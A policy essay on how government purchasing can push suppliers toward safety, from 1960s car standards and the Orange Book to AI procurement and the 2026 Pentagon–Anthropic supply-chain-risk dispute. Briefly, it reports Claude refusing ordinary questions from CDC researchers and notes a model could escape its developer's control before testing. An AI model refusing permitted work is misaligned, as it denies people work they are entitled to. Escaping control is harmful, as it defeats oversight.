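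Only a small share of the government's new vehicles had airbags. In 1986 GSA bought no airbag cars because it could not agree on a price with Ford, the only American manufacturer offering them as an option. The next order, for 1,500 cars, cost $12 million, or $8,000 a car, and brought the total to 6,500, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags*. At 50,000 vehicles a year, GSA would have bought about 150,000 over those three model years, so roughly 96% had no airbag.

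It is hard to give the fleets much credit for the later spread of airbags, because a general mandate came first. In July 1984, seven months before the first fleet delivery, Dole signed an order requiring driver airbags or automatic seat belts in all new cars by 1989, according to Automotive Fleet's *An Estimated 15,000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years* (2004). The title's figure is a government estimate of lives saved by all airbags in the twenty years after that order, not just those in the fleets. Automotive Fleet's *Chrysler Introduces Driver-Side Air Bags* (1988) reports that Chrysler made driver airbags standard on six car lines in 1988, shortly before the deadline.

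However, the order let carmakers choose automatic belts instead, so it did not guarantee that they would install any airbags. Several insurance companies also bought airbag Tempos for their own staff. Several thousand cars with a good safety record could well have helped a carmaker decide that airbags were the better way to comply. On this view, the mandate created the market and the government's purchase helped determine which technology carmakers chose, but no study separates the two effects.

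### The Orange Book

Computer security was a more difficult problem for the government, because nobody can tell by looking at a computer whether it will protect secret information. In the late 1960s the American armed forces began to use computers that many people could share at once. The Air Force's airlift command, whose flights were mostly unclassified, wanted to handle its occasional secret missions on the same computer as its other work, including work by staff without security clearance. A panel of experts reported in 1970 that no existing technology could do this safely.

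*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how the Defense Department first paid contractors to build secure systems and then, in the late 1970s, decided to evaluate the systems that computer companies already sold. Lipner commented on drafts of the evaluation rules as an outside expert, and later managed a project at Digital Equipment, a large computer maker, to build a system that would meet them.

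In 1981 the Defense Department set up an evaluation centre inside the National Security Agency (NSA), its electronic intelligence agency. Two years later the centre published its criteria, known as the Orange Book because of the cover. A revised version became a department standard in December 1985. Companies could submit products for free evaluation. Products that passed went on a public list, which companies could mention in advertisements and agencies could use in their contracts.

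The criteria ranked products in a single series of classes, from D, for products that failed evaluation, up to A1. Congress had let GSA name individual devices for cars, but the centre wanted buyers to be able to ask for one grade. Schaefer, who was the centre's chief scientist and helped write the criteria, explains why in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* He recalls a colleague arguing that purchasing officers know how to specify a purchase but not how to compare rival technical designs. The last column of the table adds up Lipner's yearly figures, which count some products more than once because the centre evaluated several versions of them.

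| Class | Main additions | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can limit who opens their files, at least by group | 1 |
| C2 | The system identifies each user, keeps a log, and clears storage before another user gets it | 32 |
| B1 | Secrecy labels on data, with rules that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | Security built into the design, and a search for hidden leaks | 6 |
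| B3 | Security software simplified, and alerts in real time | 5 |
| A1 | Mathematical methods to show that the design follows the security rules | 4 |

The step from C2 to B1 shows what a higher class demanded. In a C2 system, the owner of a file decides who may use it. For example, supervisors may be allowed to read a salary file that only department managers may change (Chokhani, 1992). This protection fails if the owner runs a program that secretly copies the file to somewhere less protected. In a B1 system, every file and every user has a label such as "secret" or "top secret". A program can read only files at or below its own level and can write only to files at or above it. A malicious program running at the top-secret level can still read a top-secret file, but it cannot copy the contents into a file that a user with a lower clearance could open.

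At B2 the manufacturer also had to find indirect leaks and measure how fast they could carry data. For example, a user with secret clearance may be unable to open a top-secret file but still be able to learn whether a file of that name exists. A malicious program could use such signals to send information out one bit at a time. Chokhani says that a company could add the features required for classes up to B1 to an existing product, but from B2 upwards it had to design the system for security from the start.

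### How evaluation worked, and how long it took

Chokhani describes four stages of evaluation. Two or three evaluators first visited the company and judged whether the planned design could reach its target class. While the company built the product, a team of three to five answered questions about the rules and read early documents. When the design was final, five to eight evaluators studied it in detail and wrote a report for a board of senior experts. If the board's concerns were met, the last stage covered testing, further analysis and, where the class required it, a review of the code and proofs. Ideally, evaluation would run alongside development, so that the rating and the product would be ready at about the same time.

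In practice companies waited much longer, partly because evaluators could not agree on what the rules meant. The Orange Book's C2 requirements, for instance, covered access to "named objects", and companies and evaluators argued about whether these included the channels that programs use to exchange messages. Schaefer says even the people who wrote the book often disagreed about what it meant. The centre treated each ruling like a precedent in court, so a decision went through rounds of proposals, comments and revisions that took weeks, months or even years. A company choosing between two designs could get no reliable advice until the ruling came out, and correcting a wrong choice was very expensive.

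The rulings also made the rules stricter. In Schaefer's experience, they always seemed to add a requirement. Evaluators began to demand detailed design documents for C2 and B1 products, although the book required little design documentation for them. Lipner says that companies hired people to write these documents for the evaluators, and that the companies' own engineers did not use them.

An early evaluation showed that results could be hard to predict. A draft of the criteria had named RACF, an IBM security product, as an example of class C2, but in 1984 the centre gave it only a C1. Lipner recalls that RACF fell short because it did not clear old data from storage before reusing it, while Schaefer blames the log, which IBM let customers switch off to make their systems faster. If two people close to the programme remember different reasons, an ordinary supplier must have found it hard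 to know what would pass.

By the time a product had its rating, the version on sale was often several releases ahead of the one the centre had examined. Some companies gave up because the hardware had become obsolete. Digital began planning its A1 system in 1981 and had a working prototype by 1984, but did not start full customer trials until late 1989. By then the computer it ran on was slow and expensive compared with Digital's newer models, and many customers had moved from shared machines to individual workstations. Lipner cancelled the system in 1990 because he did not think enough people would buy it. A network security system called Blacker did reach A1 in 1991, after five years of evaluation.

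### "C2 by '92"

The centre had expected companies to reach C2 quickly and then move on to higher classes, but by 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or higher. The centre therefore put more effort into the lower classes, under the slogan "C2 by '92". A 1987 government policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, which was meant to encourage manufacturers to have their ordinary products evaluated.

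Lipner thinks this worked, at least in getting more products evaluated. Most large manufacturers submitted their standard operating system for evaluation, so an agency would have found it hard to buy one that had not been evaluated. But the increase came late. By his figures, the centre completed 30 evaluations of all kinds by the end of 1992 and 46 in the following six years, 28 of them in 1994 and 1995.

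Lipner leaves open whether manufacturers would have added the C2 features anyway. Individual passwords and logs are useful to any business with more than a few computer users, so much of what the policy achieved might have happened without it. The government spent money evaluating features that other customers also wanted, and it had far less success with the features that only it wanted.

### Why the safer systems did not sell

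The government often failed to buy what it had asked for. Schaefer describes an Air Force purchase that called for a B2 system when only one, Honeywell's Multics, was on the list. The purchasing officer rejected the requirement because it would have shut out every other supplier. The rule against such requirements protects taxpayers from paying too much, but here it also meant that the first company to reach a higher class could not count on extra sales.

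Other buyers made the opposite mistake. Many contracts required A1 when B1 would have been enough, and at least one required A2, a class that had been dropped because nobody knew how to build it. Suppliers also complained that agencies asked for strong security and later waived or weakened the requirement, much as they did with Ada. People sometimes used a system without a rating if it was useful. Smith (2013), in *TCSEC*, recalls working on an NSA project to pass email between secret and less secret networks. The system never finished its A1 evaluation, partly because the NSA was not set up to pay for it, but he heard that military command centres were still using it about two decades after the Orange Book appeared.

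The safer systems were also unpleasant to use. The Naval Research Laboratory tried a message system based on the secrecy labels and found it almost unusable. Schaefer could not persuade the evaluation centre's own director, or most of its office chiefs, to use any commercial product on the centre's list, even during the "C2 by '92" campaign.

Private customers had even less reason to buy. Banks do not sort their staff by security clearance, and they worry more about someone changing an account than about someone reading it. With so few buyers, each sale had to cover a larger share of development and evaluation costs. This raised the price and slowed improvement, which drove away more buyers. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of the first version of SCOMP, the first system to reach A1, and never recovered its costs.

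### Was the idea wrong, or only the process?

Lipner concludes that the harm probably outweighed the good. He accepts that the Orange Book made manufacturers pay more attention to security and eventually led to an international evaluation scheme. But he thinks the government was too small a customer to change how companies built products, and that hardly anybody valued the features it demanded at the higher classes.

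Its defenders blame the execution. Schaefer still thinks the ladder of fixed classes was right, and he regrets that decades later essentially no commercial system in use had the protection of a B2 Multics. He attributes the damage to vague wording, inexperienced evaluators and slow rulings, which left companies unable to predict what an evaluation would cost. Roger Schell, the centre's first deputy director, goes further, arguing in *Information Security* that researchers already know how to build systems whose protection outsiders can verify, but that the field lacks the "discipline, tenacity and will" to use them. Schell has an interest in this view because he runs a company that sells such systems, though he held it long before.

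Lipner has the better evidence on the market, since bank managers would not have wanted secrecy labels even if evaluation had been quick. The evidence on security is less clear. He notes that from the late 1990s, when outside researchers began to publish flaws in commercial software, evaluated products withstood attack no better than others. But few of those products came from the higher classes, so this is weak evidence about how Schell's kind of system would have done. In 2014 the American body that had taken over from the centre concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost, and limited itself to testing specific features.

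### Signatures instead of tests

The government's next large attempt avoided the evaluation problem by relying on software makers' own statements instead of evaluations. In May 2021, after several serious cyber attacks, President Biden signed an executive order on computer security. The White House budget office followed it in September 2022 with a memo requiring agencies to get a signed statement from the makers of software they used. MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements* reports that a standard form was not ready until March 2024.

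The form covered how a company worked, not how secure its product was. A company had to state, for example, that it developed its software in a protected environment and used tools to look for vulnerabilities. The practices came from a longer list by NIST, the federal standards agency. Lipner, in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, says that companies only had to declare that they followed the selected practices, without producing a document describing their methods or supplying evidence. Companies had some reason to be truthful, because lying to the federal government can be a crime, but normally nobody checked their claims.

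On 23 January 2026 the budget office cancelled the requirement. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) reports that the office's memo called the old rules "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" and said they had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Each agency can now set its own requirements, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) says that use of the form is now optional and that the change is likely to create more uncertainty for suppliers.

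Lipner, writing as head of SAFECode, an association of software companies, disputes the complaint about the burden. He says that any company with a mature security programme could sign the form without much trouble. His main criticism is that the form covered too few of NIST's practices. He adds that one form was valid for the whole government, whereas a company may now have to prepare different papers for each agency. Industry groups rarely defend federal requirements, which makes SAFECode's view of the burden more believable. But its members may find the form easier than a small company would.

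"Unproven" is a fairer criticism than "burdensome". An agency could not learn from signatures alone whether companies that signed had fewer security flaws than companies that did not, and an honest company with poor methods could fix them only if it noticed the problem itself. The new policy does not solve this, because an agency can write its own form and still not check the answers.

### Measuring the safety of an AI model

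Some of these approaches transfer to AI better than others. The table compares the four cases before the differences matter for AI.

| Programme | What the government checked | Time involved | Did it refuse other products? | Did a general mandate follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car standards, 1965 | Whether a car had certain devices | About 15 months' notice | The law required it to | Yes, in 1966 |
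| Airbag fleets, 1985 | Whether airbags inflated in real crashes | Several years of driving | No, most of its new cars had no airbag | One was already in place |
| Orange Book, 1983 | Design, documents and test results | Often years | Rarely above C2 | Only for some government systems |
| Software statements, 2022 | A signature | Hardly any | On paper | No, and the rule ended in 2026 |

GSA's standard could list padded dashboards, but AI has few proven safety devices for a contract to list. A government could instead copy the airbag fleets by requiring suppliers to record what goes wrong when agencies use a model. That would produce evidence from real work, which laboratory tests often don't provide. But showing that failures are rare takes many trials. After *n* trials without a failure, one can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. For 167 airbags, that limit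 is 1.8%, which is informative. To show that a model fails less than once in a million uses, an agency would need about three million uses without a failure, and someone would have to check each result.

Three million uses is not many for a popular AI service, so this could work for common, easily recognised faults, such as revealing a password. It would not work for failures that are very rare, hard to notice or too serious to wait for an example. The record would also describe the model agencies had been using, when the developer might already be selling its replacement.

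### When the test takes longer than the product lasts

The Orange Book's delays would be much worse for AI. Suppose a developer replaces its model every *L* months, and an evaluation starts on the day of release and takes *E* months. Agencies can use the approved model for *L* − *E* months before a newer one appears. If *L* is 6, a four-month evaluation leaves them two months, and an evaluation of six months or more means they never have a current approved model. A five-year evaluation like Blacker's would end ten models later. Even GSA's notice of one year and 90 days would cover two or three models, so a developer would have to meet a standard written before officials had seen its product.

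One way to reduce delays is to start evaluating earlier. In the evaluation centre's second stage, evaluators worked with a company while it built the product. AI evaluators could sensibly do the same, but developers would have to give them access to unreleased models, and the evaluators would be working closely with the people they judge. Starting earlier would not have saved the Orange Book, because the longest delays came from arguments about the rules. AI evaluators would need a way to settle such arguments in days, even if some decisions turned out to be wrong, and to correct those decisions in the next round.

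Another answer is to examine only what has changed. The centre introduced such a scheme for its lower classes, so that a company could keep a rating through routine updates. While Schaefer was there, the centre could not agree on how to apply the scheme to classes B2 and above. AI models are probably less suited to this approach. An engineer who changes one part of an operating system can often show which other parts the change affects, but further training can alter a model's behaviour on tasks unrelated to the training's purpose.

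A third answer, modeled on the software statements, is to have developers sign statements about how they work, which remain valid when the product changes. A developer might declare that it tests every model for certain dangers before release and never lets the team that built a model decide alone whether to release it. This is quick, but the agency learns little about any particular model, and without inspections it learns only what the developer chose to sign. The most practical arrangement would probably combine random inspections of the developer's methods with a short, fixed set of tests for each release. Slower, deeper studies could continue after the purchase, provided the contract let the agency stop using a model that did badly.

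### Refusing to buy

Safety requirements have no effect if the government buys models that fail them. GSA had to refuse cars without the listed devices, but this caused little trouble because hardly anyone badly wanted such a car. An agency that has built its work around a particular AI model would find it much harder to refuse the next version, especially if rivals or foreign governments were already using it. The Orange Book programme had a similar problem. The centre's director and office chiefs ran the programme, but most of them would not use the products on its list.

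An agency might also find that only one developer meets a demanding standard, and face the same objection the Air Force did over Multics. It would be better to announce the standard in advance and make it binding on a fixed date, as GSA did, so that every supplier has the same chance to comply, than to lower it until two companies pass, which rewards whoever does the least. Because models change so quickly, the notice could be months instead of more than a year. The contract could also let agencies keep using an older approved model while a new one waits for its tests. They would give up some performance, but the delay would no longer be a reason for a waiver.

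The car standards are the best argument for trying, even though the government bought so few cars. They gave officials practice in writing safety requirements, and Congress had something to copy when it wanted rules for everybody. Test methods that agencies develop for their own AI purchases could serve the same purpose if the agencies publish them. Putting the basic duty in a law would also help. The car rule began as an act of Congress and was still in the federal code nearly forty years later, while the software requirement began as a memo. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) notes that the Trump administration had already dropped a plan to write the software requirement into the federal purchasing regulations, and a four-paragraph memo was then enough to end it.

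## Government contracts as leverage over AI companies

The US government bought every microchip sold in 1962, but fewer than one in 200 new cars in the 1980s. Its share of the frontier AI market looks closer to its share of the car market. A small customer normally has little power over its suppliers, but the government can also regulate them, grant or deny them access to classified work, and tell its other suppliers whom to deal with. In 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, used its purchasing powers against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

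### How much the government spends

Anthropic's figures are the most useful because the company had to describe its finances in a prospectus before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that government contracts bring in less than 1% of the company's annual revenue.

A rough calculation from the other direction gives a similar answer. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a two-year agreement with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million, or $100 million a year if the department spent all of it evenly. The table compares this annual amount with three measures of Anthropic's revenue. The first comes from Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, and the other two are quarterly figures from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, multiplied by four.

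| Measure of revenue | Revenue, $ billion a year | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Full year 2025 | 4.59 | 2.2% |
| April–June 2026, times four | 46.2 | 0.22% |
| July–September 2026, times four | 67.8 | 0.15% |

The 2025 revenue figure is the most reliable of the three because auditors must check the full-year accounts in a prospectus but usually do not check quarterly ones. However, it is out of date, because private sales have grown so fast that the same agreement fell from about 2% of revenue to a small fraction of 1%.

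All three percentages are ceilings for this agreement, because $200 million was the most the department could spend. They leave out other agencies and may also miss some defence spending, because the department got Claude through other companies' platforms and the prospectus may not count those sales as government contracts. But even if total federal spending were five times the $200 million, it would be under 1% of revenue at the latest rate.

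Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that three other American AI companies signed agreements of up to $200 million that month. For OpenAI or any other developer, $100 million a year would be at least 1% of revenue only if annual revenue were $10 billion or less.

### Other sources of pressure

The government has more leverage over AI companies than contract revenue alone suggests, because only a government can offer classified work, and a company needs a security clearance to do it. Anthropic got its Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, so a company that loses its place in classified systems could not be sure of getting it back quickly.

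The government's opinion of a company can also affect the company's dealings with private customers. According to Mint, Anthropic warned investors that the government's attitude towards it could damage its relations with commercial customers and partners.

Federal contract terms can reach a developer that never sells to the government, as Tillipman (2026) explains in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*. When an engineering firm uses an AI model in work for a federal agency, a clause in its contract may require it to impose the same terms on its suppliers. Even without such a clause, the firm has to certify that it complies with its contract, and it can face a fraud claim if a supplier's failure makes the certificate false. It therefore has good reason to demand that the developer report incidents, accept audits or limit its use of government data.

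AI developers are probably most exposed to government pressure through their computing supply. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and its partners include Amazon and Google. Google also supplies AI for classified defence systems. A government that could make its contractors choose between working with it and working with a developer would threaten the developer's ability to train and run models, which matters far more than $100 million a year.

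### What federal contracts already require

Some AI conditions in federal contracts have little to do with catastrophic risk. A presidential order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", led the White House budget office to issue principles on unbiased AI. Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, describes how the Department of Energy turned these principles into a contract clause. The clause applies to subcontractors at every level, and a supplier that breaks it can lose the contract. Another order led to general guidance on how agencies use and buy AI.

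On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. In June a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, went further by requiring defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the memorandum's AI policies. This includes contracts on which those companies are only subcontractors.

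An executive order the same month dealt with frontier models more directly, requiring officials to design classified tests for deciding when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes the decision. Tillipman compares the designation to a risk label, since it means a model is capable enough to need special handling, not that it is safe.

Under the order, a developer may ask whether its model qualifies and may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer may also help choose those partners, whose early access is meant to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but technology leaders objected and the White House cancelled the signing ceremony hours beforehand. The president signed the 30-day version twelve days later. The order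 explicitly rules out using this framework to create a compulsory licence for new models.

Government testing predates the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the federal standards agency, and its predecessor had been testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic under public agreements since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, when CAISI had already completed more than 40 assessments. In March, CAISI had also agreed to help evaluate AI on USAi, a GSA platform where agencies can try out and adopt AI systems. A week after the June order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government put the order into effect.

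### How a voluntary test could become compulsory

Tillipman argues that the promise not to license models means less than it seems, because agencies can make the same tests a condition of sale. Congress could do this openly, as it did when it required agencies to buy technology that disabled people could use. Suppliers then found it cheaper to build accessibility into every product than to keep a separate federal version. A president could impose the tests through purchasing regulations and budget office memos, and an individual agency could favour companies that take part in them.

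Suppose an agency scores bids out of 100 and awards 5 of those points for taking the government's tests. A company that takes the tests and scores 80 on everything else beats one that scores 83 but skipped them. The tests are voluntary, but the loser will probably take them next time. Once most bidders take part, the agency can make testing a minimum requirement without much protest.

FedRAMP, the federal programme for checking the security of cloud services, began as budget office guidance. It quickly became a practical requirement for selling those services to agencies, and Congress later wrote it into law. Agencies have even more reason to rely on a central test for frontier AI, since few purchasing officers can judge whether a model could help someone attack a computer network.

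This account explains convincingly how a preference hardens into a rule for companies that want to sell to the government, but not how much frontier developers want to. Tillipman calls the government "the largest buyer". It may be the largest single customer, but that is weak evidence that its contracts matter much to a company that gets over 99% of its revenue elsewhere. OpenAI did promise to comply within days of the order, and Anthropic praised the order. But as Tillipman notes, companies that join a voluntary scheme early can also help write its terms and argue that no compulsory one is needed. Anthropic was in court against the government at the time, so the hope of new contracts at most partly explains its support.

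Tillipman's objection to secrecy is stronger. A developer has no right to see its assessment or the threshold it must meet, and the order gives it no way to challenge the result. Companies found the Orange Book's requirements hard to predict even though the government had published them, and a classified threshold would be harder still to predict. Tillipman accepts that the test questions must stay secret, because developers would otherwise train models to pass them. But she proposes that CAISI publish the general method and let accredited outside assessors do much of the testing, while the intelligence agencies supply secret details of threats.

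In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a more direct link, under which developers would have to undergo a safety review before receiving federal contracts. The covered designation could not serve as that review, because a powerful model with excellent safeguards and an equally powerful one with none could both receive the designation. An agency would still need a separate standard for deciding which to buy.

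### What Anthropic and the Pentagon each wanted

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute so far and sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Defense Department used special versions called Claude Gov. The terms for Claude Gov were looser than the commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

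These limits were only written terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see what the department did with Claude. The department had not treated the limits as a security risk when it vetted Anthropic for its clearance.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace all its limits on use with "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to wage lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to cover, so a promise to act lawfully would not be enough.

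The department held that a supplier should not decide what the armed forces may do. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

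Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

### The sanction

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk and barred all defence contractors from doing business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. Read literally, the ban would have required Google to choose between supplying Anthropic with computing and working for the Pentagon. Hegseth formally designated the company under two laws on 3 March. Three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

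Immediately after the announcements, the department was still negotiating a contract with Anthropic and described the two sides as "very close". Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. She made the same point about the threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

### Two courts, two answers

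Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. In California, Lin blocked the measures before her on 26 March while the case continued. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the department obtains AI during a war (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*).

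Lin's final ruling, on 27 August, was almost entirely in Anthropic's favour. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had dropped its main technical argument, that Anthropic could secretly access Claude after delivery, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Lin added that the department was free to choose another supplier but could not impose a much wider ban as a punishment.

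On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation, two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read the statute before it, a 2018 law on supply chain security, as covering any product that might fail the government, whatever the supplier's motives. The majority did not dispute Lin's view that the law in her case requires a hostile motive, or her finding that Anthropic had none. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law also requires a hostile motive. At a hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

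The two statutes explain only part of the difference. Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its opinions, a claim the appeals court rejected.

The appeals court relied on two pieces of evidence that Claude might be unreliable for the department. The first was that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. This evidence is weak because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The second was that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. This matters more, and it is hard to reconcile with Amodei's public statement that the company had never objected to a particular operation. A commander could reasonably worry that the company would raise such an objection in the middle of a battle.

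In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, and two days later the full court had not agreed to a rehearing. Morse thought the court would probably agree because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

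Going into December 2026, the wider ban had therefore been struck down, but the narrower one was in force. The Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors did for it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors and subcontractors who rely on Claude for government work still risk breaking their contracts.

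### Did the pressure work?

The government's leverage over Anthropic partly worked. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations, before any sanctions, but kept the last two even when threatened with losing all its government business. By 1 May xAI, Google and six other technology companies had agreed to supply AI for the department's classified systems. This may be weak evidence of leverage, since by Hegseth's account the other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's objections, so they may have had no limits to give up.

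Anthropic kept growing after the sanction. Its revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which ended four weeks after the formal designation, to $11.6 billion in the second. Harris and Cho report that contractors became more cautious about using Claude but that public adoption surged. Publicity from the dispute may have contributed to that surge.

However, these figures do not measure the effect of the full ban, which Lin blocked six days before the second quarter began. The growth in that quarter shows only how Anthropic fared after losing its main defence customer. If Google, Amazon and every other firm with a defence contract had been forced to drop Anthropic, it might not have survived.

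Anthropic claims that its exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that draws on Reuters and Al Jazeera. No court has awarded damages based on this estimate. The 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million, so if the estimate is right, most of the loss came from elsewhere, such as nervous private customers or government contracts that Anthropic had hoped to win.

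Switching suppliers was also hard for the department, and a buyer that needs the best product has less leverage over its maker than one that can easily go elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-June the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, so up to a third still depended on a supplier it had called a security risk more than three months earlier. In August Lin noted that the government was discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model with strong cybersecurity skills.

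### When the buyer objects to the safety limits

Proposals to reward safety through purchasing usually assume that the government will want more safety than the supplier offers. Arbel, for instance, proposes giving companies that lead on safety priority for government contracts. In this dispute, a supplier lost its contracts because it insisted on limits it considered necessary for safety.

The department's defenders would dispute that description. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, as saying in November that "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do". He gave battlefield management and weapons development as examples. Those are much broader than the two limits that the California court described, but his general point is reasonable. An army cannot rely on a product whose maker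 may forbid its use, and voters cannot remove a chief executive as they can a government.

Limits on use are also different from safety tests, so a government may want fewer limits and more tests. The Trump administration took roughly this position in 2026, demanding "any lawful use" in January and seeking early access to models for testing in June. A developer could satisfy both by testing its model thoroughly and letting the armed forces decide how to use it.

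Safety testing can show that a model should not be used for some purposes. Anthropic said that its own training and testing had shown Claude was not safe for lethal autonomous warfare. If so, limiting its use was the only safety measure available. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a court filing by 17 former officials, who argue that no company can keep a commitment to develop its products safely if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to a designation. They overstate the case slightly, since Anthropic kept its commitment and accepted the loss, but a smaller company that depended on defence contracts probably could not have done so.

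The ruling could also make developers less willing to tell the government that their models sometimes refuse orders or behave unpredictably. The appeals court counted a past refusal by Claude, which Anthropic had helped to fix, as evidence against the company. A purchasing rule meant to improve safety would need to protect suppliers that report faults promptly, and to state in advance which limits on use an agency accepts.

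### What a purchasing condition can reach

A contract gives an agency the most control over the product it receives. The agency can, for example, require tests before delivery or reserve the right to stop using a dangerous version. Other customers benefit only if the developer sells them the same product.

AI companies can make separate versions of a product more cheaply than carmakers can. Claude Gov had different terms from the commercial version, and its monitoring could record a risk score for a request but could not intervene. The government's version had fewer restrictions, but a developer could just as easily give it more restrictions than the commercial one. A government condition is more likely to spread to commercial products if it applies to the underlying model before the developer makes separate versions, as the tests in the June order might.

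Those tests still come late, because the 30 days of access begin after the developer has built a model that it wants to release to partners. By then its own staff may have been using the model for months. Financial Express reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, so a model can do much important work inside a company before any customer sees it. A test before sale would come too late if somebody had already stolen the model or if it had escaped its developer's control.

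An agency could try to reach this earlier stage by setting conditions for the company as well as the product. It could require the developer to protect unreleased models from theft, report serious incidents during training, and tell the government before giving a powerful new model wide access to the company's systems. Security clearances are a precedent, since the government already vets a whole company before trusting it with secrets. But clearance officials know fairly well what to look for, whereas experts still disagree about what makes training safe.

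Checking compliance would also be difficult. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it had to trust the Pentagon to respect the contract. An agency would likewise have to trust a developer's account of its training, unless the contract gave inspectors access to the company's computers and records. Granting that access would mean revealing some of the developer's most valuable secrets to keep a customer that provides under 1% of its revenue, and many developers would probably prefer to lose the contract.

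The government has stronger tools as a regulator than as a customer. When Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer, its private customers did not lose access to any models. But when the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026, the company switched them off for every customer to comply. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

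## Paying only for success: prizes and purchase guarantees

The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic capped what the department could spend. A cap is little help to a company deciding whether to build something new, which wants to know the least it will earn if it succeeds. Prizes and purchase guarantees, the two main forms of pull funding, set that minimum in advance.

A prize pays a fixed sum to whoever reaches a stated result first or best. An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product that meets a specification, or to top up its price, made before anyone produces it in quantity. Because the commitment pays for each unit, the supplier has to manufacture the product and find people who will use it, whereas a prize winner can stop after making one copy.

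### The commitment problem

Suppose a factory costs $100 million to build and can then make 100 million doses of a vaccine for another $1 each. A government says it will pay $2.50 a dose, which would leave the company a profit of $50 million. But once the factory is built, the company would rather accept any price above $1 than leave it idle. If the government then offers $1.20, the company will take it and recover only $20 million of the $100 million it spent. A company that expects this won't build the factory, even though both sides would have gained from the original deal.

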